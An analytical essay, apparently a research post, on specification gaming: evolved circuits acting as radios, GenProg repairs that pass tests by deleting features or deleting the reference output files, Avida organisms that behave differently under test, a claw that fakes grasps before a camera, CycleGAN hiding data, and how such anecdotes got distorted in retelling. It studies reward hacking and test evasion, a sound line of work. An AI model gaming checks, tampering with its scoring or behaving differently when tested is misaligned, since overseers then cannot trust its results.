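At ordinary distances the first term correctly keeps atoms apart. But as r shrinks to zero, the first term only rises to A while the second falls without limit, so the formula gives two atoms in the same place an infinitely low energy. A search that can place atoms anywhere will find this region, which physicists who start from realistic arrangements never go near.

The physicists patched the model to rule out overlapping atoms. The new results had very low energy but broke a different law of physics, and at that point the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues list the case as a badly specified fitness function, but it could equally be called a faulty simulator, because the same energy model served as both the fitness function and the simulator.

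### Q*bert and hide-and-seek

In 2018, a team at the University of Freiburg, including Patryk Chrabaszcz, reported on agents that played the decades-old Atari game Q*bert. The team trained them with evolution strategies, an old and simple kind of evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes to the numbers in a neural network and moves the network towards the versions that score best. The network chose moves from the pixels on the screen, and its fitness was the game score.

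One agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. It collected the points for killing the enemy, and because a known bug kept the game from deducting a life, it could repeat this until the researchers' limit of 100,000 frames. A second agent completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game failed to advance to the next level. The platforms blinked, and the agent's score kept rising while it moved around more or less aimlessly. The display only goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times. Lehman and colleagues put the agent's score at nearly a million, against a previous record of around 24,000.

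Even the original developers of Q*bert, who had worked on a different version, did not know of this bug. It is therefore hard to blame the researchers for carelessness, since they were using a finished commercial game. The bug also makes the score less useful for comparing algorithms, because an algorithm that scores forty times as many points is not forty times as good at the game.

Dharna and colleagues find that reinforcement-learning agents also break the intended limits of their environments. A well-known example is OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, in which two teams of agents played in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that they could move or lock in place. The hiders gained reward when all of them were out of sight and lost it when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers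 used ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders began locking the ramps away first. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter.

Box surfing, as OpenAI called it, was possible because agents moved by applying a force to themselves and could do so even while standing on a box. If an agent held onto the box beneath it, the box moved too. Later in training, the hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter. In another variant, hiders exploited the contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area. The hundreds of millions of games played in training tested the physics far more than any person could have.

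Whether box surfing counts as specification gaming is debatable. The seekers were supposed to find the hiders and did, and OpenAI wanted to see what strategies the competition would produce. The surfing violated only an assumption about how bodies move. In Q*bert, by contrast, the highest-scoring agent had more or less stopped playing the game.

### The evolved radio

The evolved radio is the most useful evidence that exploits like those in the simulator cases are not just software faults that better software would remove, because it arose in a physical circuit, and the laws of physics cannot contain a bug.

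In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output signal repeats 25,000 times per second. A conventional oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge is released. Large capacitors are difficult to build into chips, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without any. He had built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different ways by setting electronic switches. The computer could set up a new circuit in less than a thousandth of a second, and it scored each one by measuring its actual output.

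Networks of transistors very rarely oscillate by chance. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation in preliminary experiments, evolution had almost nothing to select. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise, to get the process started. This was reward shaping in all but name. The resulting fitness function was

fitness = a + k · (L/H) · (T − |T − f|), if f is above 60 Hz,

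and simply a otherwise. Here a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, L and H are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and T is the target of 25 kHz. The ratio L/H rewards a steady frequency. (The limit of 60 Hz was there to exclude the hum of the British mains supply, at 50 Hz, so the experimenters had thought about interference.) The computer waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle and then took 20 samples, one every tenth of a millisecond. The whole measurement therefore covered 2 milliseconds, which is 50 cycles at the target frequency.

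Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. These were the first circuits evolved directly in hardware to reach their target frequency. But some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably when Bird and Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope. Their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and the signals stayed steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

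The fitness function suggests how this came about. The frequency meter worked only for signals stronger than 10 millivolts. Below that, a circuit could improve its score only by strengthening any stray signal, which raised the amplitude term, a. Above 10 millivolts, the frequency term also counted. If k is the meter's conversion factor, as the paper's notation suggests, that term was worth up to 3, while an amplitude of 30 millivolts added only 0.03. So a circuit that picked up a fairly steady signal near the right frequency could score almost as well as a true oscillator. The radios' output was just above the meter's threshold, which fits this explanation.

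Nobody had supplied the circuit with an aerial, so it used the copper tracks printed on the board to pick up radio signals. The tracks were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit extremely sensitive to weak electric fields. Bird and Layzell confirmed this sensitivity by showing that the output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close to the circuit and fell again if the person was earthed. They describe no test with the nearby computers switched off, so the evidence for the source of the signals is less direct than the evidence for the aerial. The circuit is a radio only in a loose sense, because it picks up and amplifies signals but receives no message.

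Other circuits on the board depended on their surroundings too. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current was escaping to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the experimenters replaced transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. These oscillators were fragile, but they met the stated aim because they did oscillate in the laboratory. The radios were a clearer case of gaming because they generated no oscillation of their own.

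### What the hardware adds

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio and regarded it as only the second device ever to construct a new sense for itself as animals do, by putting existing parts to a new use. The first was an electrochemical device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, which grew metal threads in a solution and could distinguish two tones after about half a day of training. Bird and Layzell thought a simulation could practically never produce such a device, because its programmer has to decide in advance which features of the world can affect the circuit. A simulated laboratory would have contained radio waves only if the programmer had included them.

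The researchers had direct evidence that the real circuits depended on something missing from their model. The simulated oscillators did not oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected the physical circuit to have.

Their argument needs some qualification in the light of Q*bert and the carbon atoms. It is true that a program can do only what its code allows, but the programmer often does not know what that is. Q*bert's makers had in effect allowed the blinking platforms without deciding to. What physical hardware changes is the prospect of a repair. One can correct Euler's method or a collision rule, and then that fault is gone. In the laboratory there was no faulty line to correct. The designers would have had to shield the board, measure for longer or test each circuit in several rooms, and each of these measures protects only against influences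 that somebody has thought of or happened to vary. (Whether the ease of repair in software makes those cases weaker evidence is a separate question.)

Testing in varied conditions seems the most promising of the three, and it has some support from biology. Bird and Layzell point out that organisms in a stable environment evolve to depend on its peculiarities, while general solutions appear only where conditions vary. They also warn that constraints have a drawback, since the freedom that led to the radio also lets evolution find unconventional designs. Adrian Thompson, for example, had used a small corner of a chip to evolve a circuit that distinguished a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without any of the timing components an engineer would have used. It worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and performance got worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit.

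### How blind variation finds an exploit

The algorithm had only a score for each random change to the switches, with no description of an aerial, the laboratory or what Layzell wanted. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) remarked that nobody knew how the circuit "figured out" that the track on the board would work as an aerial, but nothing in the experiment figured this out. The article quotes Bird's guess that one sudden mutation had made it possible to pick up radio frequencies.

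An exploit only has to score well and be easier to reach than the intended solution to win in an evolutionary search. A rough calculation shows how much the second condition can matter. Sims typically used populations of 300 and replaced four-fifths of them in each generation, so a run of 100 generations tested about 24,000 different bodies. Suppose one body in 10,000 scores well by falling and one in a million scores well by walking. If the bodies were independent random draws, the run would have about a 91 percent chance of including a successful faller and about a 2 percent chance of including a successful walker. The rates are invented and real offspring resemble their parents, but the difference arises because there are more ways to fall over than to walk, and it doesn't require any preference for cheating.

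An experiment with real robots gives this some support. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels to make robots drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, the robot steers smoothly by making small corrections, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead. The researchers found that an extremely large share of the possible settings produced spinning, while the textbook solution required a delicate balance found in only a tiny region. Spinning did what the designers wanted and even coped better with high speeds, so it was not an exploit. Like an exploit, though, it succeeded because it was common among the candidates and scored well.

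Inheritance lets evolution build on small gains. A creature that falls a little further than its rivals, or a circuit that amplifies a little more noise, leaves more copies, and later mutations start from those copies. Layzell's radios therefore did not have to appear complete. A better amplifier earned a higher score even before its output was near the right frequency, and the same reward for noise helped the real oscillators get started. Evolution produced both radios and oscillators with the same fitness function on the same board, and it took an oscilloscope to tell them apart because the fitness measurements were not enough to distinguish them.

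## Programs and robots that satisfied the test or the judge

Layzell's computer measured each circuit for 2 milliseconds, so a radio's output only had to look like an oscillator's for that long. Software tests have a similar weakness. A programmer runs a program on a few inputs, checks the outputs, and infers that it will work on other inputs too. This is usually reasonable when a person wrote the program, because that person was trying to make it work. An optimizer scored on the tests is only searching for a program that passes them, and an incorrect program can pass and get full marks.

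### Program repairs that passed the tests

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software. The user supplies the program and a set of tests. The program already passes most of them, but fails at least one because of the bug. GenProg makes altered copies by deleting, copying and swapping pieces of the existing code, and keeps the copies that pass the most tests. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, applied the method to low-level machine instructions with the fitness function

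fitness = w₁ · (old tests still passed) + w₂ · (bug tests now passed),

where w₂ is generally larger than w₁. A typical program came with five tests of existing behaviour and one that exposed the bug.

*Automatic Program Repair with Evolutionary Computation* (Weimer, Forrest and colleagues, 2010) reported that the method repaired several kinds of defect in 11 production programs. The best source on its failures is a keynote talk by Weimer, one of its creators. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) described an early trial on a web server called nullhttpd. Attackers could exploit a bug in how the server handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. Five tests covered ordinary behaviour such as fetching a page. GenProg's repair removed POST altogether, which stopped the attack and broke none of the five tests. With a sixth test, presumably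 one that used POST legitimately, GenProg produced a good repair.

The empty list comes from the same talk. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, and wrote tests that checked whether the output was in order:

y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ.

GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list has no items to be out of order. They did not check that the output contained the same items as the input, so a program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would also have passed. Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair but doesn't say what the added tests were. Comparing the items in the output with those in the input would have ruled out the empty list.

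In another experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, as Lehman and colleagues recount, although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran. With the files missing, the test function gave perfect scores to that candidate and to all its peers, which had done nothing to earn them. (This is closer to reward tampering than the empty list is, because the candidate changed the data that determined its score.)

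Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer for this story, but the paper doesn't contain it. Weimer says in a single line of his talk that the repair was to delete the trusted output and print nothing. Lehman and colleagues' later, fuller account is still first-hand, since Schulte, Forrest and Weimer are among its co-authors.

Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got working repairs in all these cases by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour, but do not say how the problem of the deleted files was fixed. Schulte and colleagues ran candidates inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, because randomly altered machine code can do almost anything. This protects the real computer, but a candidate could still access a reference file inside the virtual machine.

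Weimer's talk also describes candidates that slept forever, which got around a limit on processor time because a sleeping program uses none. In trials on the programming language PHP, two pieces of test software disagreed about how the operating system encodes a program's exit status, so the tests passed a GenProg program that always crashed. Other mishaps were probably accidents. Candidates emailed the developers so often that Amazon, which hosted the experiments, sent a warning about spam, but the emails presumably earned no points.

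Weimer recommended checking every test to see whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. For example, a program that prints nothing will pass a test that fails only when a certain error message appears.

### How often a passing repair was correct

Other researchers later counted the faulty repairs, which is unusual for these stories. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published repairs of GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the repairs did not even produce correct outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed, because the software that evaluated them had errors. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives the corrected results for a benchmark of 105 defects,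 some of which were really changes in functionality.

| System | Defects with a correct repair | Defects with a repair that passed the tests but was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 2 | 16 |
| RSRepair | 2 | 8 |
| AE | 3 | 24 |

GenProg found repairs that passed the tests for 18 defects, but only one in nine was correct. Most of the passing repairs by the three systems, including all the correct ones, were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. Qi's team then built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found at least as many correct repairs as the other systems had.

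Deleting code is sometimes the correct repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) shows that, for one PHP bug, Kali's repair was equivalent to the human developers' fix, which removed the faulty condition entirely. But if a test suite uses a feature only to trigger its bug, the tests cannot distinguish a correct deletion from one that destroys something useful. Random search also finds deletions early because each is a single small change.

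Schulte and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that a repair could damage behaviour no test covered, but wrote that this had not been a problem in practice. The recount suggests that this was optimistic, although it used a different benchmark. Another study of GenProg and RSRepair, summarized in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), found that repairs fitted too closely to the tests often broke functions with few tests, and that test suites with higher coverage led to better repairs.

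Weimer expressed the quality of a program repair as the minimum of the quality of the repair technique and the quality of the test suite. This is slightly too strict, since a technique sometimes finds a correct repair even with a weak suite. But it explains why a better search alone does not prevent repairs that pass the tests without fixing the bug. The same problem has returned with language models that pass tests without solving the task.

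### Organisms that passed the screen

Charles Ofria's experiment used Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete. According to Caltech's description of the research, they compete for processor time and do not evolve towards a preset target. Avida has no fitness function, so a program that copies itself faster leaves more copies. Programs that perform certain tasks, such as calculations on numbers they receive, run faster and so replicate faster.

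Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the advantage of performing tasks from the advantage of being robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication from speeding up. After every mutation, the system paused, put the new organism in a separate test environment and timed how fast it copied itself. It eliminated any mutant that outpaced its parent.

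Replication rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that he had been supplying the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly otherwise. In an early account in the science magazine Discover (2005), they stopped processing numbers instead. Either behaviour would have let a mutant pass the test, because it only had to replicate no faster than its parent, and an organism that skips its tasks loses the extra speed it gets from them.

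Suppose that out of a million mutants, a thousand replicate 10 percent faster everywhere, and one replicates 10 percent faster except on the test inputs. The screen removes the thousand because they replicate faster during the test, and it keeps the one. If that mutant's descendants multiply 1.1 times as fast as their rivals in each generation, then after 100 generations they outnumber an equally old rival line by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000 to one, as long as there is room. Selection for speed therefore continued, but the screen restricted it to speed that did not appear in the test.

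Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as in the normal environment. An organism could no longer tell the two apart by their numbers. This helped, but replication rates kept improving, because organisms evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. If an organism performs a task with probability p, it gets through the test with probability 1 − p and afterwards benefits a fraction p of the time. Its average benefit is then proportional to

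p(1 − p),

which is greatest at p = ½. An organism that always performs the task fails the test, and one that never does gains nothing. The random inputs themselves may have served as the coin toss, for instance if an organism performed the task only when it received an odd number. And since the system tested organisms only when they mutated, one lucky pass was apparently enough for all their exact copies.

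Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This limited the replication rate in the environment where the organisms were evolving, without relying on a sample from a separate one.

Randomizing the inputs solved a simpler case from the same collection. Kai Olav Ellefsen and his colleagues wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its most recent reward. Randomizing the order removed the only pattern these networks depended on. It did not stop Ofria's organisms, because any mutant that slipped past the screen still gained from replicating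 faster.

### What "playing dead" adds to the mechanism

Ofria told Discover that the organisms had tricked him, and he described them as saying "Let's play dead" because something was coming to kill them. This description credits the organisms with knowledge of a threat and a plan for escaping it. The mechanism requires only a sequence of instructions that affects some numbers differently from others. The mutation that produced the sequence occurred before its first test, and organisms without such a sequence either stayed slow or failed the screen. No individual organism had to learn anything. The organisms "recognized" the test only in the sense that their behaviour depended on the inputs.

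The words used to describe Ofria's organisms affect what people take the case to be evidence for. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, presents it as a real instance of a danger described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system behaves well during testing because it realizes that people will then release it, and misbehaves once they can no longer stop it. Muehlhauser's own definition is broader and covers a system that learns to detect a test, hides its undesired properties there and shows them elsewhere. Ofria's organisms roughly fit that definition if "learns" can refer to a population over many generations, but they do not fit Bostrom's scenario, which requires a system that understands what the test is for.

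The experiment is still a warning about testing, because selection alone, without any understanding, produced organisms whose test results did not predict their behaviour elsewhere.

### A claw in front of the camera

People can judge many things that they cannot easily put into a formula, such as whether a robot has done a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train agents that had no access to a reward function. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one. (The person can also call it a tie or say that the clips cannot be compared.) A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign a reward to every step so that the totals for the clips, R₁ and R₂, explain the choices:

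P(the person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the predictor to make the person's choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to maximize the predicted reward. The person then compares clips of the new behaviour, mostly pairs for which several versions of the predictor give different predictions. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

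OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Christiano and colleagues' paper on the same project has no grasping task, so the original record is the post's few sentences and an animation, which don't give the number of comparisons or runs.

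The exploit works because a single camera view loses depth. If the camera is at the origin and looks along the z axis, a point (x, y, z) appears in the image at a position proportional to

(x/z, y/z).

With the camera at the origin, an object at (x, y, z) appears at the same position in the image as the point halfway to the camera, (x/2, y/2, z/2). A claw anywhere along that line of sight can therefore seem to be touching the object. A real grasp requires the right depth and finger movement, but an arm moving at random will pass in front of the object fairly often. If a person prefers those clips, the predictor assigns more reward to that position, and training makes it more common. Dharna and colleagues write that the model learned to "deceptively" shape what the person saw, but the agent received only the predicted reward and needed no notion of a person or a camera.

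OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for evaluators to estimate, and reports that this dealt with the problem. OpenAI does not say in the post whether the robot then learned to grasp.

Christiano and colleagues knew that people can reward only what they can see. They removed the usual penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from their robot tasks because an observer can't see torques. They also told the contractors comparing clips to judge only events they saw. This makes the answers consistent, but a robot that only appears to grasp an object gets as much credit as one that does.

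More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed the claw's behaviour, since the evaluators would have kept approving false grasps. A failure in the video game Pong had a different cause. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but did not learn to score, which led to endless volleys. A program made these comparisons using the game's true score, so the judgments were correct. The predictor had been trained on too little of the behaviour that appeared later, a problem that continued feedback can solve.

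The judge can also be another neural network. Dharna and colleagues describe CycleGAN, a system that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the photographs from the maps. One network checked whether the maps looked real, and a separate part of the score measured the reconstruction. The system hid details of the photograph in the map as an almost invisible pattern. A roof's black dots, for example, reappeared in the reconstruction although the map showed only plain grey. The map looked right and the reconstruction was accurate, but the system had not learned the translation the researchers wanted.

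### Faulty checks and faulty simulators

When Sims's creatures twitched their way through simulated water, they really did move fast according to the program's physics, and the score recorded this correctly. The fault was in the simulated world. GenProg's sorting program, by contrast, really did return an empty list, Ofria's organisms copied themselves by Avida's rules, and the claw was where the simulator had put it. What failed was the check, which covered too little of what had happened. (The PHP crashes are a mixed case, because a bug in the test software turned a failure into a pass.)

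This makes a lasting fix harder than it is for a simulator, which a programmer can check against known physics. A better test suite covers more inputs but usually leaves others untested. Even a test that checks for both the right order and the right items only shows that a program sorted the lists it was given. Ofria got further by dropping the separate test and measuring replication directly, but a programmer cannot run a program on every possible input, and an evaluator cannot watch a robot from every angle.

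How long an exploit survives also depends on how much it outperforms the intended behavior. A correct sorting program would have scored as well as the empty list, and an evaluator would presumably have liked a real grasp at least as much as a false one. Those searches found the exploits because they were easier to reach, so one more test or a few white lines could be enough to rule them out. In Ofria's experiment, organisms that stayed slow lost out to those that passed the screen and then replicated faster. Selection therefore continued to favor getting past the screen after he changed the inputs, until he tracked the replication rates themselves.

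## How the stories were collected and retold

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen ended a graduate course on AI at the University of Texas at Austin with a tournament. The students' programs played noughts and crosses on a board without edges, where five in a row wins. Most of them searched ahead through possible moves. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm, and it could name squares very far from the rest of the game. The algorithm evolved a strategy of doing this straight away, which won a lot of matches. The other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

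For about twenty years, this story probably had no citable source. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of the master list made in April 2024 or earlier, lists the 2018 version of Lehman and colleagues' collection as the story's original source.

Lehman and colleagues explain why such results usually went unpublished. When evolution derails an experiment, the experiment often fails to answer its original question, so the researchers fix the bug, refocus the work and treat the episode as a nuisance. Surprise is also subjective, which makes it awkward to report in a scientific paper. The stories instead spread by word of mouth, as jokes in research groups and comic relief during talks, which presumably favoured the funny ones. Lehman and colleagues call this an oral tradition and warn that it loses some stories and distorts others.

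### Three collections

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, covering the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author. They sort the 32 anecdotes into four groups, and only two of these, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging, are mainly about searches that exploited somebody's mistake. In the other two, evolution did better than the experimenters had thought possible, or arrived at a solution resembling one in nature.

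Krakovna began her master list by merging existing lists, including those by the writer Gwern Branwen and the researchers Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. She also drew on Lehman and colleagues. The list had grown from 30 examples in April 2018 to about 50 by the time she reviewed the project, around the start of 2020, because readers had sent in 20 more through a public form. She estimated that she had spent ten hours on the project, and credited the hard work of finding and summarizing cases to the people who had compiled the earlier lists or sent in examples. Ten hours for 50 entries is 12 minutes each, which is enough to tidy up a summary and decide whether the behaviour counts as specification gaming, but hardly enough to check an experiment.

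The list doubled in two years, to around 60 entries by April 2020. It then almost stopped growing, at least until the later copy was made. That copy has 62 entries, with no original source more recent than 2021.

Dharna and colleagues widened the search to all of machine learning. Sixteen of their 26 anecdotes are new accounts by the scientists involved. Dharna and colleagues took the other ten from public sources such as papers and interviews, sometimes asking the researchers for details. They looked for surprises in work that had some other purpose, and left out most staged tests, in which experimenters build a scenario to see whether a model will, for example, blackmail someone. Like Lehman and colleagues, they include successes. Their first group includes AlphaGo's Move 37 and Libratus, a poker program that unsettled professionals by betting many times the amount in the pot.

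| | Lehman and colleagues | Master list | Dharna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where cases came from | A call to mailing lists | Earlier lists, then a public form | New accounts, papers, interviews and blog posts |
| Filter | The best of 90 submissions | Clear cases of specification gaming | Surprises in work not designed to provoke them |
| Main check | The experimenters are co-authors | A reference to an original source | The experimenters' own words, with some follow-up |
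| Output | 32 anecdotes | 30 entries in 2018, 62 in the later copy | 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new |

Adding these numbers together would count many cases more than once. Fourteen of the 62 entries in the copy of the master list either credit Lehman and colleagues or name them as the original source. The circling boat, the claw in front of the camera and CycleGAN's hidden patterns appear both in the master list and in Dharna and colleagues' collection, of which Krakovna, Lehman and Clune are co-authors. If two of the collections agree about a case, this is often because one got it from the other. (All three filters also keep out the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so none of the collections can show how common gaming is.)

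A first-hand account is a good check on what happened and a weaker one on why it happened. One of Dharna and colleagues' new stories concerns PAIRED, a training method with three learning programs. The first, the adversary, designs levels for two players called the antagonist and the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist both try to raise

antagonist's score − protagonist's score,

which should lead to levels that are difficult but possible. The researchers tried the method on a simulated robot, letting the adversary change the resistance of its joints during an episode. Training failed, apparently because the adversary used noticeably stronger forces on the protagonist. Dharna and colleagues give the story the heading "PAIRED Agents Learned to Collude", but the researchers never fully established how the adversary told the players apart. The antagonist may have helped by returning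 to positions that the adversary could recognize, though this is a conjecture. An adversary that hindered one player without any help from the other would have produced the same gap in the scores.

Readers can more easily separate the report from the commentary where Dharna and colleagues print a researcher's own words. Peter Whidden, for example, describes training an agent to play the game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded it for reaching screens that did not closely match any it had already stored. The agent soon left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. His account includes the fix and how easy it was, details that a one-line summary usually leaves out.

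### Why the list spread

Krakovna had not expected the master list to become as popular as it did. She later thought one reason was that people enjoyed it, since many posted their favourite examples on Twitter. A spreadsheet with one row per case is also easier to refer to than scattered blog posts, and the people who had sent in examples could feel that it was partly theirs.

Krakovna also found her list useful in arguments. When people hear about a single exploit, they tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole. According to Krakovna, 50 examples make it easier to see that this approach doesn't scale, because they don't look obvious in hindsight the way a single loophole can. Lehman and colleagues were also worried about hindsight, and they ask readers to make allowances for experimenters who failed to foresee problems that seem obvious once explained.

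Krakovna's argument depends on the number of cases, so the reliability of each entry matters. Most rows in the copy cite a research paper, and separate columns list the original source and whoever passed the example on. Other rows have much weaker sources. In one, an image classifier supposedly worked out the labels of pictures from where the files were stored on a hard drive. The source is a comment on the forum Hacker News, under an article about Microsoft's employee-ranking system. Another row cites a tweet in which the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner describes it learning to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back. Both stories are plausible, but neither entry includes a video or paper that would let readers check it.

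At least one entry does not seem to fit the definition, because nothing in it suggests that an optimizer was raising a score. Computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous attacked players with absurdly powerful weapons, and the list quotes an explanation that a networking fault had merged the properties of different weapons. In another entry, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge made a key reappear, apparently through a flaw in the software that ran the game, though a note adds that this may be an intentional feature.

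These doubts barely weaken Krakovna's argument, because they affect only a handful of rows and dozens of well-documented cases remain. They matter more to someone who picks out a single row. One user of the list wrote that it had replaced examples invented on the spot with examples known to have happened, but not every entry is certain to have happened.

Research papers by Dharna and colleagues and by Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) cite the 2020 DeepMind overview, which introduced the list to a wider audience, as a source for the term "specification gaming". Nishimura-Gasparian's examples are reasoning models that have exploited their specifications since late 2024. Teachers use individual cases. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a teaching sheet for the textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, tells the story of the circling boat and asks students how the experimenters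 could have avoided the exploit. The technology site Hackaday covered the list in November 2018 in *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System*.

### How food and poison became a mushroom classifier

The Hackaday article includes the food-and-poison experiment, in which the best networks ignored the objects and relied on their alternating order. Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune had designed it to study catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier knowledge when it learns a new task. In each simulated lifetime, a network encountered a set of objects several times and received a reward or punishment for eating them. For instance, an apple might be food and a mushroom poison.

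The experimenters reassigned the objects at random in every generation, so the apple could be poisonous in the next. If the assignments had been fixed, the networks could have evolved to have the right answers from birth, without needing to learn anything.

The experimenters discovered the trick when they examined the networks, and easily stopped it. All three co-wrote Lehman and colleagues' collection, so its account is first-hand.

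In the copy of the master list, the same experiment is about networks that evolved "to classify edible and poisonous mushrooms" and did not learn any features of the "input images". The apples have gone, and Lehman and colleagues mention no images. They do compare the networks to a blind person who can identify poisonous mushrooms by colour, which may be where the idea of a mushroom classifier came from. The Hackaday article, which is based on the list, describes an AI "trained to identify toxic and edible mushrooms" and adds that it turned out to be unreliable in the real world. (The copy is undated and may be later than the article, so the list's wording in 2018 could have been different.)

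The network could not have failed in the real world, because the experiment had no real-world counterpart. The experimenters decided at random which objects were poisonous, so even a network that did exactly what they wanted would have known nothing about actual mushrooms and would only have been good at learning new pairings. The retelling also turned a flaw that researchers found and fixed in their own experiment into a faulty product that could have poisoned someone. This makes the story more alarming and removes the evidence that an ordinary inspection was enough to catch the problem.

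Each change to the story was understandable. Shortening it to fit a spreadsheet row removed the random assignments, which are hard to explain briefly but are the reason the experiment was not about mushrooms. Without them, a reader would naturally assume that the networks were meant for use on real mushrooms and had failed.

### The boat in later accounts

After ten years of retelling, accounts of the CoastRunners case still include the lagoon, the fires and the three targets, but other details have changed. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game and group it with the games of the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games for testing agents. Broadview Press also calls it an Atari game.

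OpenAI's original post does not mention Atari. It describes running CoastRunners through Universe, OpenAI's software for training agents on many games and programs, and the description of the post's opening picture refers to a "web game interface". OpenAI's published sample code for Universe starts another racing game, Dusk Drive, which was written for Flash, a system that ran games inside web browsers. CoastRunners was therefore probably a browser game too, and quite possibly a Flash game, although OpenAI does not name its platform.

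The mistake is minor, but it affects how Dharna and colleagues explain OpenAI's choice of reward. They say that researchers conventionally used the in-game score as the reward in Atari experiments, which makes the choice look routine. OpenAI gave a more specific reason, which was that it had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. They also attribute the post, which Clark and Amodei wrote, to "Amodei et al. (2016)". That is their reference for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that appeared six months before the post.

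Krakovna and colleagues change a different detail. They write that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks, which suggests that the researchers had added a bonus to help it learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were part of the original game, and the researchers' mistake was to rely on them. Someone who knows only the later version might conclude that researchers should avoid adding bonuses, but that would not have helped here.

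The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* differs most from the original. The database collects reports of harm from AI systems, and it describes the boat case as one in which OpenAI "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI". It lists the timing as "Post-deployment". But the agent belonged to an internal benchmark, and OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game. The only report attached to the entry is OpenAI's post. The main incident date, 22 December 2016, is one day after the post appeared and does not indicate when the agent was trained.

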